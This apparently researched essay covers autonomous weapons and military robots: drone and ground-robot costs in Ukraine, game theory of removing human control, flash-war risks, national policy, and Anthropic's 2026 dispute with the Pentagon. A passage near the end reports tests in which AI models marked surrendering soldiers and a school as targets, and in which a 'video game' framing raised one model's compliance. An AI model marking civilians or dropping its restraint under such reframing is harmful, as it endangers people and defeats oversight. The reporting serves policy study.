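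Recognizing surrender is harder still, because a machine may misjudge it even when its sensors work perfectly. The laws of war forbid attacks on wounded or surrendering fighters. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may not interpret signs of surrender reliably, because these can depend on context, conduct and intent. A soldier who walks forward with a rifle held over his head is probably surrendering, but he could also be wading across a stream and holding it up to keep it dry. People misread these signs too, but they can shout a question and wait for an answer.

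News reports describe several cases of Russian soldiers surrendering to Ukrainian ground robots. People steer most of these robots, so an operator was probably watching through the camera and judging what the soldiers meant. The cases show that a person can accept a surrender from a distance, but not that software can recognise one. Robots would have to be able to tell who is a prisoner before they could treat prisoners better than frightened soldiers do.

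### Which tasks machines do better

Autonomous machines have their clearest advantage over soldiers in shooting down incoming missiles, as ships' anti-missile guns do. These guns draw power from the ship and do not have to cross rough ground, so they avoid most of the problems that limit robots elsewhere, although decoys are still a problem.

In close air combat, software probably already aims and reacts faster than a pilot once it knows where the enemy is. Public tests have not shown whether it also finds the enemy sooner or handles jamming and deception better. They also do not show that an AI pilot would win a real air battle, and in some ways they were not designed to measure that.

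Robots have most convincingly taken over soldiers' work in supply and evacuation. They carry more than a person and commanders can accept losing them, although they are slow and nearly all of them need an operator. These jobs are also good candidates for real autonomy, since they often involve a known route and a limited set of decisions. A robot that could finish its delivery or drive home after losing contact with its operator would remove one of the main causes of failure, and it would not have to choose any targets. Humanoids add little in these jobs. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a defence institute in Taiwan, told Reuters that wheeled, tracked or four-legged robots would generally be easier to deploy in large numbers for simple logistics and reconnaissance.

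Machines are also well suited to watching an area, provided someone recharges them, because they don't get bored. They can still miss a person hiding under a box, so for now the best arrangement is probably for a machine to raise the alarm and a person to check the image.

Robots have a mixed record in assaults, and almost all of the evidence comes from remotely operated ones. Ukraine says they have helped take a few positions, and they can open an attack in which many soldiers would die if infantry led it. There is no good evidence that autonomous robots can do this, and the ground gets rougher and jamming gets worse as a robot approaches the enemy.

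Soldiers still do the work of clearing buildings, holding captured ground and taking prisoners. To do these jobs, a machine would have to climb stairs, open doors and distinguish fighters from frightened civilians, often where the radio link is weakest. Malcolm Davis, a defence analyst in Australia, told Reuters that humanoids were not practical on the battlefield yet but "could very well be" in five to ten years. Robotics has progressed quickly enough to make that plausible, though humanoids will probably be able to do the walking and lifting before they have the judgment to recognise a surrender.

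## Are they cheaper than soldiers?

Whether a machine is cheaper than a soldier depends on how cost is measured. The purchase price is what an army pays the manufacturer. Lifetime cost adds expenses such as operators, repairs, transport and batteries until the enemy destroys the machine or the army scraps it. Cost per effect divides total spending by results, such as targets hit or loads delivered. Soldiers have no purchase price, so they can be compared with machines only on the other two measures. In Ukraine, where few drones or robots last long, cost per effect is usually more informative than lifetime cost.

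### Cost per hit

For a weapon that an army can use only once, the formula is:

cost per effect = unit cost ÷ chance that one unit achieves the effect

A drone that hits its target one time in five needs five attempts per hit on average, so each hit costs five drones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $500 drone hits its target 15 percent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,330. Adding $200 of terminal guidance raises the drone's price by 40 percent. If the success rate then rises to 75 percent, the cost per hit falls by more than 70 percent, to about $930. The guidance would pay for itself at any success rate above 21 percent.

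The best public data on drone success rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS paper for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Operators told her that missions by small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50 percent. Drones that fly the final approach on their own succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time, so a unit can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a guidance module for about $50 to $100.

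Official spending gives a rough idea of what the drone itself costs. Ukraine paid about $330 million between January and late April 2026 for more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and jamming systems that front-line units ordered directly, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). That is about $1,800 per item, but the ground robots would have raised the average, so a small FPV drone probably costs less. The calculations below use an assumed price of $900.

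At $900 per drone, a hit by a typical pilot costs $6,000 to $9,000, and one by a highly skilled pilot costs $1,800 to $3,000. With a guidance module and the higher success rate, a hit costs about $1,200 to $1,400. Guidance therefore saves the most money with typical pilots, who can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

These savings may be too optimistic. Some of the people who gave Bondar the success rates make or sell guidance systems, and a "hit" only means that the drone struck within a "reasonable radius", so a tank may survive it. Her paper also describes the improvement as three to four times, although a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is closer to five. In 2024 Ukraine began buying only 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. If the savings were already so large, commanders had good reason to want more, so supply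 or performance probably limited purchases. Many drones also needed a digital camera in place of an analogue one, and the price of a module may not include it.

Even so, it is hard to doubt that guidance saves money, because it costs so little compared with the drones that miss. An army can save this money without buying autonomous weapons, since a person still picks the target.

### What a soldier costs

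According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, an American recruit with at least four months of service received $2,319 a month in basic pay from April 2025, or about $27,800 a year. Basic pay is typically about three-fifths of a service member's regular compensation (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The rest consists of housing and food allowances and a tax advantage on them.

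Pay is only part of what the government spends on service members. The U.S. Air Force requested $41.8 billion for its roughly 320,000 active-duty personnel in fiscal year 2026, or about $130,000 per person. The full cost is higher because most of the money for recruiting offices, training bases, military hospitals and veterans' benefits comes from other budgets. Pensions alone include retired pay, government contributions to a savings plan and a bonus for staying in the service, according to the Office of Management and Budget.

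This cost has also grown. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, a July 2026 briefing on military pay, cites a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate that compensation per service member, after inflation, was 4.1 times as high in the 2026 budget as in 1970. CBO (2023) cautions that its per-person figures show trends rather than an average wage. The trend still favours machines, which usually become cheaper as factories make more of them.

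Ukraine's largest single expense for a soldier may be the payment to the family if the soldier is killed. A ground robot operator with the call sign Hornet told the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, in *Robotic warfare*, that his life was worth 15 million to the state. He presumably meant hryvnias (about $350,000), since Ukraine promises that sum to the family of a soldier killed in action. The United States pays a death gratuity of $100,000, plus life insurance.

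### What a ground robot costs

A Ukrainian manufacturer told Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, that ground robots cost between $2,000 and $40,000, depending on size and capability. The TerMIT, a common tracked carrier that can haul 300 kg and travel 10 km on one battery, starts at $12,000, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *TerMIT Drone and the Future of Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Ukraine*. Government contracts suggest similar prices. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Ukraine had signed 19 contracts worth about $250 million towards a goal of 25,000 robots. If the contracts covered no more than 25,000 robots, the average price was at least $10,000.

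A robot can make more than one trip, so the formula for single-use weapons does not apply. The cost of losses per trip is the robot's price divided by the number of trips it survives. *FUTURE WARFARE*, an article on the industry website Robot Today, puts the price of a typical logistics robot at $15,800 to $18,400 and its life at seven or eight trips, which comes to about $2,300 per trip. The article is enthusiastic about robots and some of its figures are hard to trace, but Hornet's estimate of about one million hryvnias ($23,000) per robot is not much higher.

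The robot carries 150 to 200 kg per trip, which would take about eight soldiers carrying 20 kg each. If one of them died, the payment to the family would be about 150 times the cost of the robot's trip. The robot saves money if each soldier's chance of dying on the trip is above roughly one in 1,200. Robot Today puts the chance of death or injury for people carrying supplies in the worst sectors at 70 to 90 percent. That seems too high for an average, since no unit could supply itself for long at that rate, but a tiny fraction of it would be enough for the robot to save money.

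Ukraine's robots are cheap mainly because sending soldiers instead is so deadly, and the comparison looks very different where soldiers are likely to survive. At $2,300 per trip, one delivery a day costs about $830,000 a year in lost robots, more than six times the Air Force's personnel budget per airman. A robot would last longer on a quiet route, but a driver would also be safer there and could carry far more by truck.

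Failed trips can greatly raise the cost of each delivery. A Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. If every failure destroyed a $17,000 robot, each successful delivery would cost four robots, or $68,000. Units can recover some of the robots that fail, so the real figure would be lower.

Delivery robots also need people to prepare and operate them. Frontliner's reporters followed one delivery by the Khartiia corps. Mechanics loaded the robot onto a trailer, a pickup truck towed it for an hour, a sergeant and other soldiers packed it with supplies near the front, and an operator dozens of kilometres away steered it to the position. New robots arrive unfit for combat, so technicians must first program them and add communication modules, in a workshop that runs day and night with no days off. If, for example,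 such a delivery took the full-time work of four people at the American cost of $130,000 a year each, and they made one delivery a night, labour would add about $1,400 per trip.

RAND notes that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs, though the army can lose a robot without losing its operator. More autonomy could cut labour costs if one person could supervise several robots. But RAND also points out that crossing a battlefield without an operator takes a great deal of computing power, which makes a robot considerably more expensive if the computer is on board. Following a truck through a drone's camera is much easier, and a $100 module can do it.

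### Why humanoids cost more

Robot Today lists Foundation's humanoid, the Phantom MK-1, at about $150,000. Foundation hopes to make 40,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 for less than $20,000 each, according to Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026). That would be a drop of more than 85 percent, and the company ran short of cash in October. Robot Today also lists a Chinese humanoid, Unitree's H1, at roughly $16,000, but this figure is probably for the much smaller G1, which Unitree launched at that price.

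The table compares humanoids with wheeled or tracked carriers at delivering supplies. It assumes that every machine survives seven and a half trips, which favors the humanoids, and it counts only the cost of lost machines.

| Machine | Price | Load | Cost per kg delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Ukrainian logistics robot | $17,000 | 175 kg | $13 |
| Phantom MK-1 | $150,000 | 20 kg | $1,000 |
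| Future Phantom, at Foundation's target price and with the load it claims for the MKII | $20,000 | 90 kg | $30 |

Even if Foundation meets its targets, its humanoid would cost more than twice as much per kilogram as the carriers Ukraine already uses. Wheels and tracks are also easier to repair than a humanoid's many motors, and a humanoid uses power just to stay upright. *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) adds that wheeled and tracked robots have a lower profile, which may help them survive.

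A humanoid could still be the cheaper machine for some jobs. If wheeled robots can't climb a staircase, a $150,000 humanoid that succeeds one time in three could get a load to the top for at most $450,000 on average. An army would also have to consider whether a small aerial drone could fly in through a window instead.

Robots with wheels or tracks aren't always cheap either. In May 2025 the US Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle, a tracked armed robot, when each was on course to cost almost $3 million. The army later announced a new competition with a price cap of $650,000. Robot Today attributes most of the cost to software for driving off-road, resisting jamming and connecting to the army's networks. Robot dogs range from about $3,000 for a Chinese commercial model to more than $150,000 for an American military one. An army's requirements can affect a robot's price as much as its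 shape does.

### Machines compared with other machines

A commander who wants to destroy a bunker is more likely to be choosing among artillery, an aerial drone and an armed ground robot than between a robot and a soldier with a rifle. One $30,000 ground robot costs as much as about 33 FPV drones at the assumed price of $900 each. At Bondar's success rates, those drones would score about 3 to 5 hits without guidance and 21 to 25 with it, so an armed ground robot has to achieve a lot to be worth the same money.

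This probably helps explain why so few ground robots are used in combat. Tencore, which makes the TerMIT, has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots and says that "a very small number" are used in combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

Armed robots make more economic sense when they have to stay in one place. In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days, far longer than any small drone can stay in the air. The robot cost between $10,000 and $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), or less than $700 per day even at the higher price. The whole operation certainly cost more per day, perhaps several times more, because drones watched the area continuously to find targets for the robot's operator, and the robot needed maintenance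 and reloading every 48 hours.

The alternative to a supply robot is often a crewed vehicle. Hornet estimated that losing two soldiers with an armoured vehicle and its equipment would cost the state about 50 million hryvnias, as much as 50 ground robots. The robot's cost advantage is smaller than 50 to 1 because a vehicle can carry more per trip, but it is still large on a road where drones hit most vehicles.

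### Networks, defences and factories

A cheap drone can need expensive support. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone usually follows a route of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. One operator told CSIS that for each mission he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, with satellite imagery, radar data and minute-by-minute instructions. The drone's price does not include the salaries of the analysts and intelligence officers who prepare these plans. Ground robots need satellite links, spare radios and repair teams near the front. Bidochko warns that an army fighting abroad would have to bring all of this, so Ukraine's costs may not be a good guide to other countries' costs.

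Networks can be cheap too. Ukraine's Zvook system listens for incoming drones and missiles with microphone stations that cost about $500 each, and Ukraine can leave many radars off until Zvook raises an alarm.

Defences raise the number of machines an attacker needs. In the invented example above, the guided drone cost $930 per hit. If nets, guns or interceptors stopped half of the drones, the cost per hit would double to about $1,870. If they stopped nine out of ten, it would be about $9,300, nearly three times the cost with the unguided drone and no such defences. Terminal guidance works well against small jammers that protect the last 200 or 300 metres around a target, but it doesn't help drones get through a net. Because defences change, success rates from one year can be a poor guide to the next. The attacker's costs also have to be weighed against what the defender spends on protection.

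Production sets another limit. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. By July 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry had contracted more than 22,000 that year, a large increase but short of its target of 25,000 for the first half (Censor.NET, *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems*, 2026). The commander of a robot platoon had estimated that Ukraine would need about 30,000 in 2026 (Haladei, *Ukrainian forces will need 30,000 ground drones in 2026, says military commander*, 2025).

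Even 30,000 robots may be too few. If each lasts seven or eight trips, the 25,143 missions in August 2026 would have used up about 3,350. Ukraine had been ordering about 3,100 a month, so either the robots now last longer or most new ones only replace losses. At $17,000 each, 3,350 robots cost about $57 million, which Ukraine can probably find more easily than 3,350 soldiers.

Larger orders should bring prices down, as Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2026) predicts, but components can push them back up. China has banned the sale of key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine. Domestic companies made about 96 percent of the aerial drones Ukraine used in 2024, but those drones may still contain foreign motors or chips. More complex machines are harder to make in large numbers. Ukraine ordered more than 200 reconnaissance drones from the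 American company Shield AI, which could build only 120 a year at the time.

### Work that has no price per hit

Comparing cost per effect is fair only if the soldier and the robot achieve the same effect. A soldier can carry water, search a cellar and calm a frightened family, while a logistics robot can only carry the water, so a comparison based on deliveries alone makes the soldier look too expensive. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* points out that Ukraine still needs infantry to clear and hold a town when Russian troops slip into it.

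Robots do not necessarily reduce an army's wage bill. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so someone who no longer has to carry ammunition will usually get another job in the same brigade. Ukraine benefits by losing fewer people it cannot replace. In a 2024 model that Bidochko cites, its General Staff estimated that systematic use of ground robots could reduce casualties in the units they support by up to 30 percent. She suggests measuring robots partly by the hours of human exposure they avoid, which is probably a better measure than money for an army short of soldiers.

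Deaths also do political damage that defence budgets don't include. People involved with Khartiia's robots told Frontliner that their work was not about saving money. Ukraine lost six robots while rescuing one stranded soldier. At typical prices they would have cost about $100,000, less than a third of the death payment, but commanders would probably have made the same choice if the robots had cost ten times as much. A government that fears the public's reaction to casualties may buy machines even if they cost more than soldiers, and low casualties may also make it more willing to fight.

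Governments differ in how much they fear that reaction. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026) reported that Ukraine's General Staff claimed 1,080 Russian troop losses and 12 destroyed Russian ground robots for a single day in May 2026. These are one side's claims about the other, and Russia has far fewer ground robots than Ukraine, but a ratio of 90 to 1 suggests that Russia was still willing to risk soldiers on work that Ukraine increasingly gives to machines.

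## Does the advantage push states to give up human control?

Ukraine has bought tens of thousands of ground robots, and people still steer nearly all of them. Some writers expect armies to loosen that control because rivals may act faster, jamming can cut operators off from their machines, and there may be too many machines for people to steer.

### Fast rivals

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, did much to bring AI into the American military. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Work used to ask how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. The worry is that the side that decides first can win even if its decision is worse. Work told the Center for Public Integrity that people fall too far behind in a war fought at machine speed, so "you've got to delegate to machines".

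The argument that military advantage pushes states to give up human control is most convincing when the human decision takes up a large share of the time available. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, a five-second wait for approval uses a quarter of that time, but the same wait hardly matters if a drone needs ten minutes to fly to a bridge.

Work himself did not conclude that people should leave the decisions to machines. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he described a plan for computers to help people decide and for crewed and uncrewed systems to fight together. In a later speech, Work (2018) said the military wanted narrow systems that choose how to carry out a given task, not Terminators. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that he also argued the United States had to work with Russia and China so that none of them created a "destabilizing" AI system.

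### Jamming and numbers

Jamming gives an army a reason to want autonomy even if its enemy has none. In a 2018 interview carried by The Verge Today, Scharre said that the US military had long wanted more autonomy because links to operators break easily. But he said that officers who ask for "full autonomy" mean a robot that gets from one place to another by itself.

How much autonomy helps against jamming depends on when the link fails. In an invented example, an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 80 of them, 60 after a pilot has marked a target and 20 before. If the drones need the link until the end, only 20 can attack. Terminal guidance, which lets a drone steer itself to a marked target, raises that to 80, and a person still picks every target. Letting the drones choose their own targets adds at most another 20.

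Where jammers cover only the last few hundred metres, an army can get most of the benefit of autonomous weapons without using them. Deep in enemy territory, a drone may be out of contact for hours. A person can still choose a fixed target such as a refinery before launch, but the drone may have to find and select a moving target, such as a missile launcher, on its own.

Large forces are also hard for people to control. Armies have squads, platoons and companies partly because no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. Scharre compares a large swarm to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which people would struggle to coordinate but machines might not.

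However, approving a drone's attacks takes far less labour than steering it. An army that steers each of 10,000 drones individually needs 10,000 pilots. If the drones fly themselves and a person spends ten seconds checking each proposed target, 28 people can check 10,000 targets in an hour. Checking them all within five minutes would take about 330 people. Large numbers are therefore a strong reason to stop steering each drone, but a weaker reason to stop approving its attacks. A person may not be able to check a target properly by looking at an image for ten seconds, though.

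### When removing control is the best choice

A simple game shows when rivalry would lead states to remove human control. Two states, A and B, each decide whether a person must approve their weapons' attacks. The numbers in the table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and each cell lists A's result first.

| | B keeps control | B removes control |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
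| **A removes control** | 3, −4 | −2, −2 |

The faster state gains 4, and the slower state loses 4. A state that removes human control loses 1 because its weapons make more errors. If both states remove control, neither is faster, and each loses another 1 from the risk of a flash war.

A does better by removing human control whatever B does, which makes removal A's dominant choice. A gets 3 rather than 0 if B keeps control, and −2 rather than −4 if B removes it. The same is true for B, so both remove control and end up with −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

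The result changes if the weapons are unreliable. If errors reduce a state's payoff by 5 instead of 1, a state that alone removes control gets −1, and each state gets −6 if both do. Keeping control is then the dominant choice. Such errors include killing friendly forces. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Good test results are only partly reassuring because, as Scharre points out, an army doesn't know what the enemy will do or how the two sides' systems will interact.

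If a high risk of flash war lowers each state's payoff by 4 instead of 1, both get −5 when both remove human control. A state whose rival has removed control is then better off keeping its own and being slower, which gives it −4. But each state would still like to be the only one without human control, so each has a reason to move first and hope that the other holds back.

Work asks about falling behind, which a state can fear without wanting to get ahead. Suppose neither state wants a war, so being faster gains it nothing but being slower still costs it 4. A state that removes control alone then gets −1, so each state now prefers to keep control as long as the other does. With these numbers, a state should remove control only if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing so.

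Mistaken beliefs could therefore start a race that nobody wants, and they are hard to correct. Breaking Defense (2017), reporting on a talk by Work, noted that outsiders can learn something about a new Russian tank from a parade, but can find out what an enemy's AI is like only in battle. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race but that the perception of one could lead states to cut corners on testing.

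Even with the original numbers, keeping human control can be the better choice if each state can check that the other is keeping it too. Suppose both states agree to keep control, and each will remove its own as soon as it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gets 3 if it goes undetected and −2 if it is caught, so cheating is the better choice on average only if the chance of detection is below 60 percent. Inspecting weapons may not make detection that likely, since a drone that needs human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

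With the payoffs in the table, removing human control is dominant only if the advantage of speed exceeds the combined losses from errors and flash war. That is plausible for a ship under missile attack, but much less so for a patrol in a crowded town, where errors are more likely and a few seconds usually matter less. Real states also have more than two options. A navy could, for example, let its ships shoot down missiles automatically but require a person to approve any attack on the enemy's ships.

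### How a flash war could start

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer set out the danger of flash war in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They argued that two autonomous forces operating close together could interact in ways nobody had foreseen, and turn a crisis into a war before people could step in. Imagine two rival fleets of armed, uncrewed boats in a disputed strait:

1. The first fleet's software mistakes sunlight on a rival boat for a missile launch.
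2. It fires in what it classes as self-defence, before any officer has seen the image.
3. The second fleet's software correctly detects an attack and returns fire.
4. The first fleet's software treats this as confirmation of the original alarm and alerts its other boats, which join in.
5. Both programs now calculate that boats which wait may be destroyed, so they fire those boats' missiles early.
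6. By the time officers understand what is happening, both sides have real losses and each has evidence that the other attacked.

Only the first step in a flash war is a misreading. After that, both programs behave as their designers intended, so better sensors would make flash wars rarer but would not stop one once it had started.

Scharre compares this to stock-market flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. An automatic five-second pause in a key futures market helped stop the fall. Exchanges now have broader "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too sharply, but Scharre notes that in war there is no good way to call a timeout. Exchanges could also cancel some of that day's trades, but a military can't undo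 the sinking of a ship.

In other respects, war is less prone to sudden collapse than a market. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover 10 km, which gives an officer time to intervene, and boats run out of missiles. A flash war is therefore most likely where forces are already close together or have very fast weapons. No one has yet seen a flash war. Automated air defences have existed since at least the 1980s, but Scharre says armed forces have not widely used the automated modes in conflict, so the lack of a disaster is only weak evidence that these systems are safe. He expects machine warfare on a much larger scale to take several decades.

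### Delays, limits and restraint

A military can build a delay into its own weapons without waiting for its rival to agree. In the example of the two fleets, the exchange would stop at step 3 if the second fleet's boats could shoot down incoming missiles but needed a person's approval before attacking other boats. The second fleet would lose whatever the enemy destroyed during the wait. Those losses would be small if the fleet were spread out and well defended, but large if one volley could sink most of it. A general speed limit on war is much harder, and Scharre says he doesn't know how one would work in practice.

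A commander can similarly limit an autonomous weapon's authority to a certain area, number of shots or kind of target, such as missiles but not crewed aircraft. The first fleet could still have fired by mistake under such rules, but a limit of one shot per boat would have kept the exchange small. The limits have to be in place beforehand, though, and officers may loosen them in a crisis because they fear losing.

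Commanders also have reasons to want control. A weapon that makes a mistake can waste ammunition, reveal a unit's position or kill friendly soldiers, and the commander may have to answer for it. Scharre reports a strong belief among senior American officers that people should stay "in the loop", although official US policy doesn't require it. He also notes that the cavalry had little enthusiasm for tanks. If autonomous forces start to win battles, officers' preferences may therefore delay autonomy but not prevent it.

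A machine might be more restrained than a frightened soldier. Because it doesn't fear death, its designers can have it hold fire until it is certain, even if it is destroyed while waiting. But restraint also requires understanding the situation. Scharre points out that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war and trust them to work out what that means. He isn't sure that AI systems will understand the consequences of their actions in the same way.

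Recent tests give some reason for doubt. The evaluation firm Vals AI showed leading AI models battlefield images and asked them to mark military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that some models marked surrendering soldiers. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, marked a school beside a military compound in 69 percent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Another Anthropic model complied with 36 percent of plain requests, but with 82 percent when the researchers claimed that the exercise was a video game. The tests used general-purpose models, not military ones, and the models marked images but did not decide whether to fire. The differences between models suggest that machines can be made more restrained, but the video game result suggests that a simple trick can undo that restraint.

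### American, Chinese and Russian policy

American leaders increasingly describe military AI as a race. Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (both quoted in Lawfare). Imperfect alignment means that AI may not do what people intend. In January 2026 he announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". The Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, criticised the strategy as costly and likely to increase the risk of future conflicts.

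The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 was the first to include a separate section for autonomy. That section totalled $13.4 billion, including about $9.4 billion for aerial drones. Another programme, Drone Dominance, has about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by 2027. But these sums overstate spending on autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them, because they include remotely operated drones and unarmed vehicles. They are much better evidence that the United States is adopting uncrewed machines than that it is giving up control of them. The rules for the autonomous warfare command that Hegseth announced in September may provide more evidence about control once they are public.

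China's government has described war as becoming "intelligentized" since at least its 2019 defence white paper. Scharre cites Chinese scholars who write of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. In Geneva, China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but only those that nobody can stop once they start and that meet several other strict conditions. A state could accept that ban and still build most weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

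Russia has opposed a new treaty on these weapons. In a talk reported by Inverse, Work quoted Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's general staff, as predicting a fully robotic unit "capable of independently conducting military operations". In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets. If this is true, Russia has already fielded an autonomous weapon, but the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it is hard to know how often the drone chooses its own targets.

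In 2023 the United States proposed a political declaration on responsible military AI. China and Russia had not signed it when Scientific American published *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*. Neither country publishes a budget for autonomous weapons that outsiders could check, so each government has to guess what the others are doing, and cautious officials will often overestimate it.

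### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon also fought Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over human control. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude for purposes such as intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

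In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. That objection applies only to current models, so it could lapse as they improve.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. The Pentagon formalised it in early March under two laws.

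The two sides disagreed about how much control Anthropic wanted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that the company had expected officials to call it in real time to request exceptions, which would be a serious problem in combat. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limits on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. She noted that the policy was only a contract term and that the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut down a deployed model.

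On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company was entitled to a permanent injunction. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Her ruling covered the designation under one of the two laws. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged the designation under the other law before the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defence work.

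On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

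The Pentagon has meanwhile moved away from Claude. In September it was preparing to take all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", as quoted in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

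He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions in dispute in February. NDTV reported that rules Anthropic announced on October 8 do bar customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. But the company's earlier terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, so the terms it would offer the military may differ from the October rules.

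The dispute is strong evidence that the Pentagon does not want a supplier to decide how it uses AI, but weaker evidence that it plans to take people out of decisions to kill. A contract for "all lawful uses" would leave the department's directive on autonomous weapons in force. However, the department can rewrite or waive that directive without asking anyone outside the government, while a restriction in a contract is harder for it to remove alone.

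Competition among suppliers could weaken such restrictions. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, one of those vendors, announced in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". How much this rules out depends on what counts as directing a weapon. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater".

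At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He saw this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the product, while Amodei had used a similar point to argue for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If they are right about the technology, a state that let such a model choose targets alone could lose more from errors than it gained, even against a faster rival.

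## What changes when soldiers cannot die or refuse orders?

Human soldiers restrain their leaders because leaders face consequences when their soldiers die, and because soldiers can refuse orders. Replacing soldiers with machines removes both restraints, even if the machines never make a mistake.

### The political cost of casualties

The argument that robots will make war more likely rests on how leaders decide whether to fight. A leader weighs what a war might gain against the losses it will bring. Soldiers' deaths are a large part of those losses, because families grieve and voters may turn against the government. If an army loses machines instead, the losses are less serious but the possible gain is the same, so some wars that leaders would have rejected seem worth fighting.

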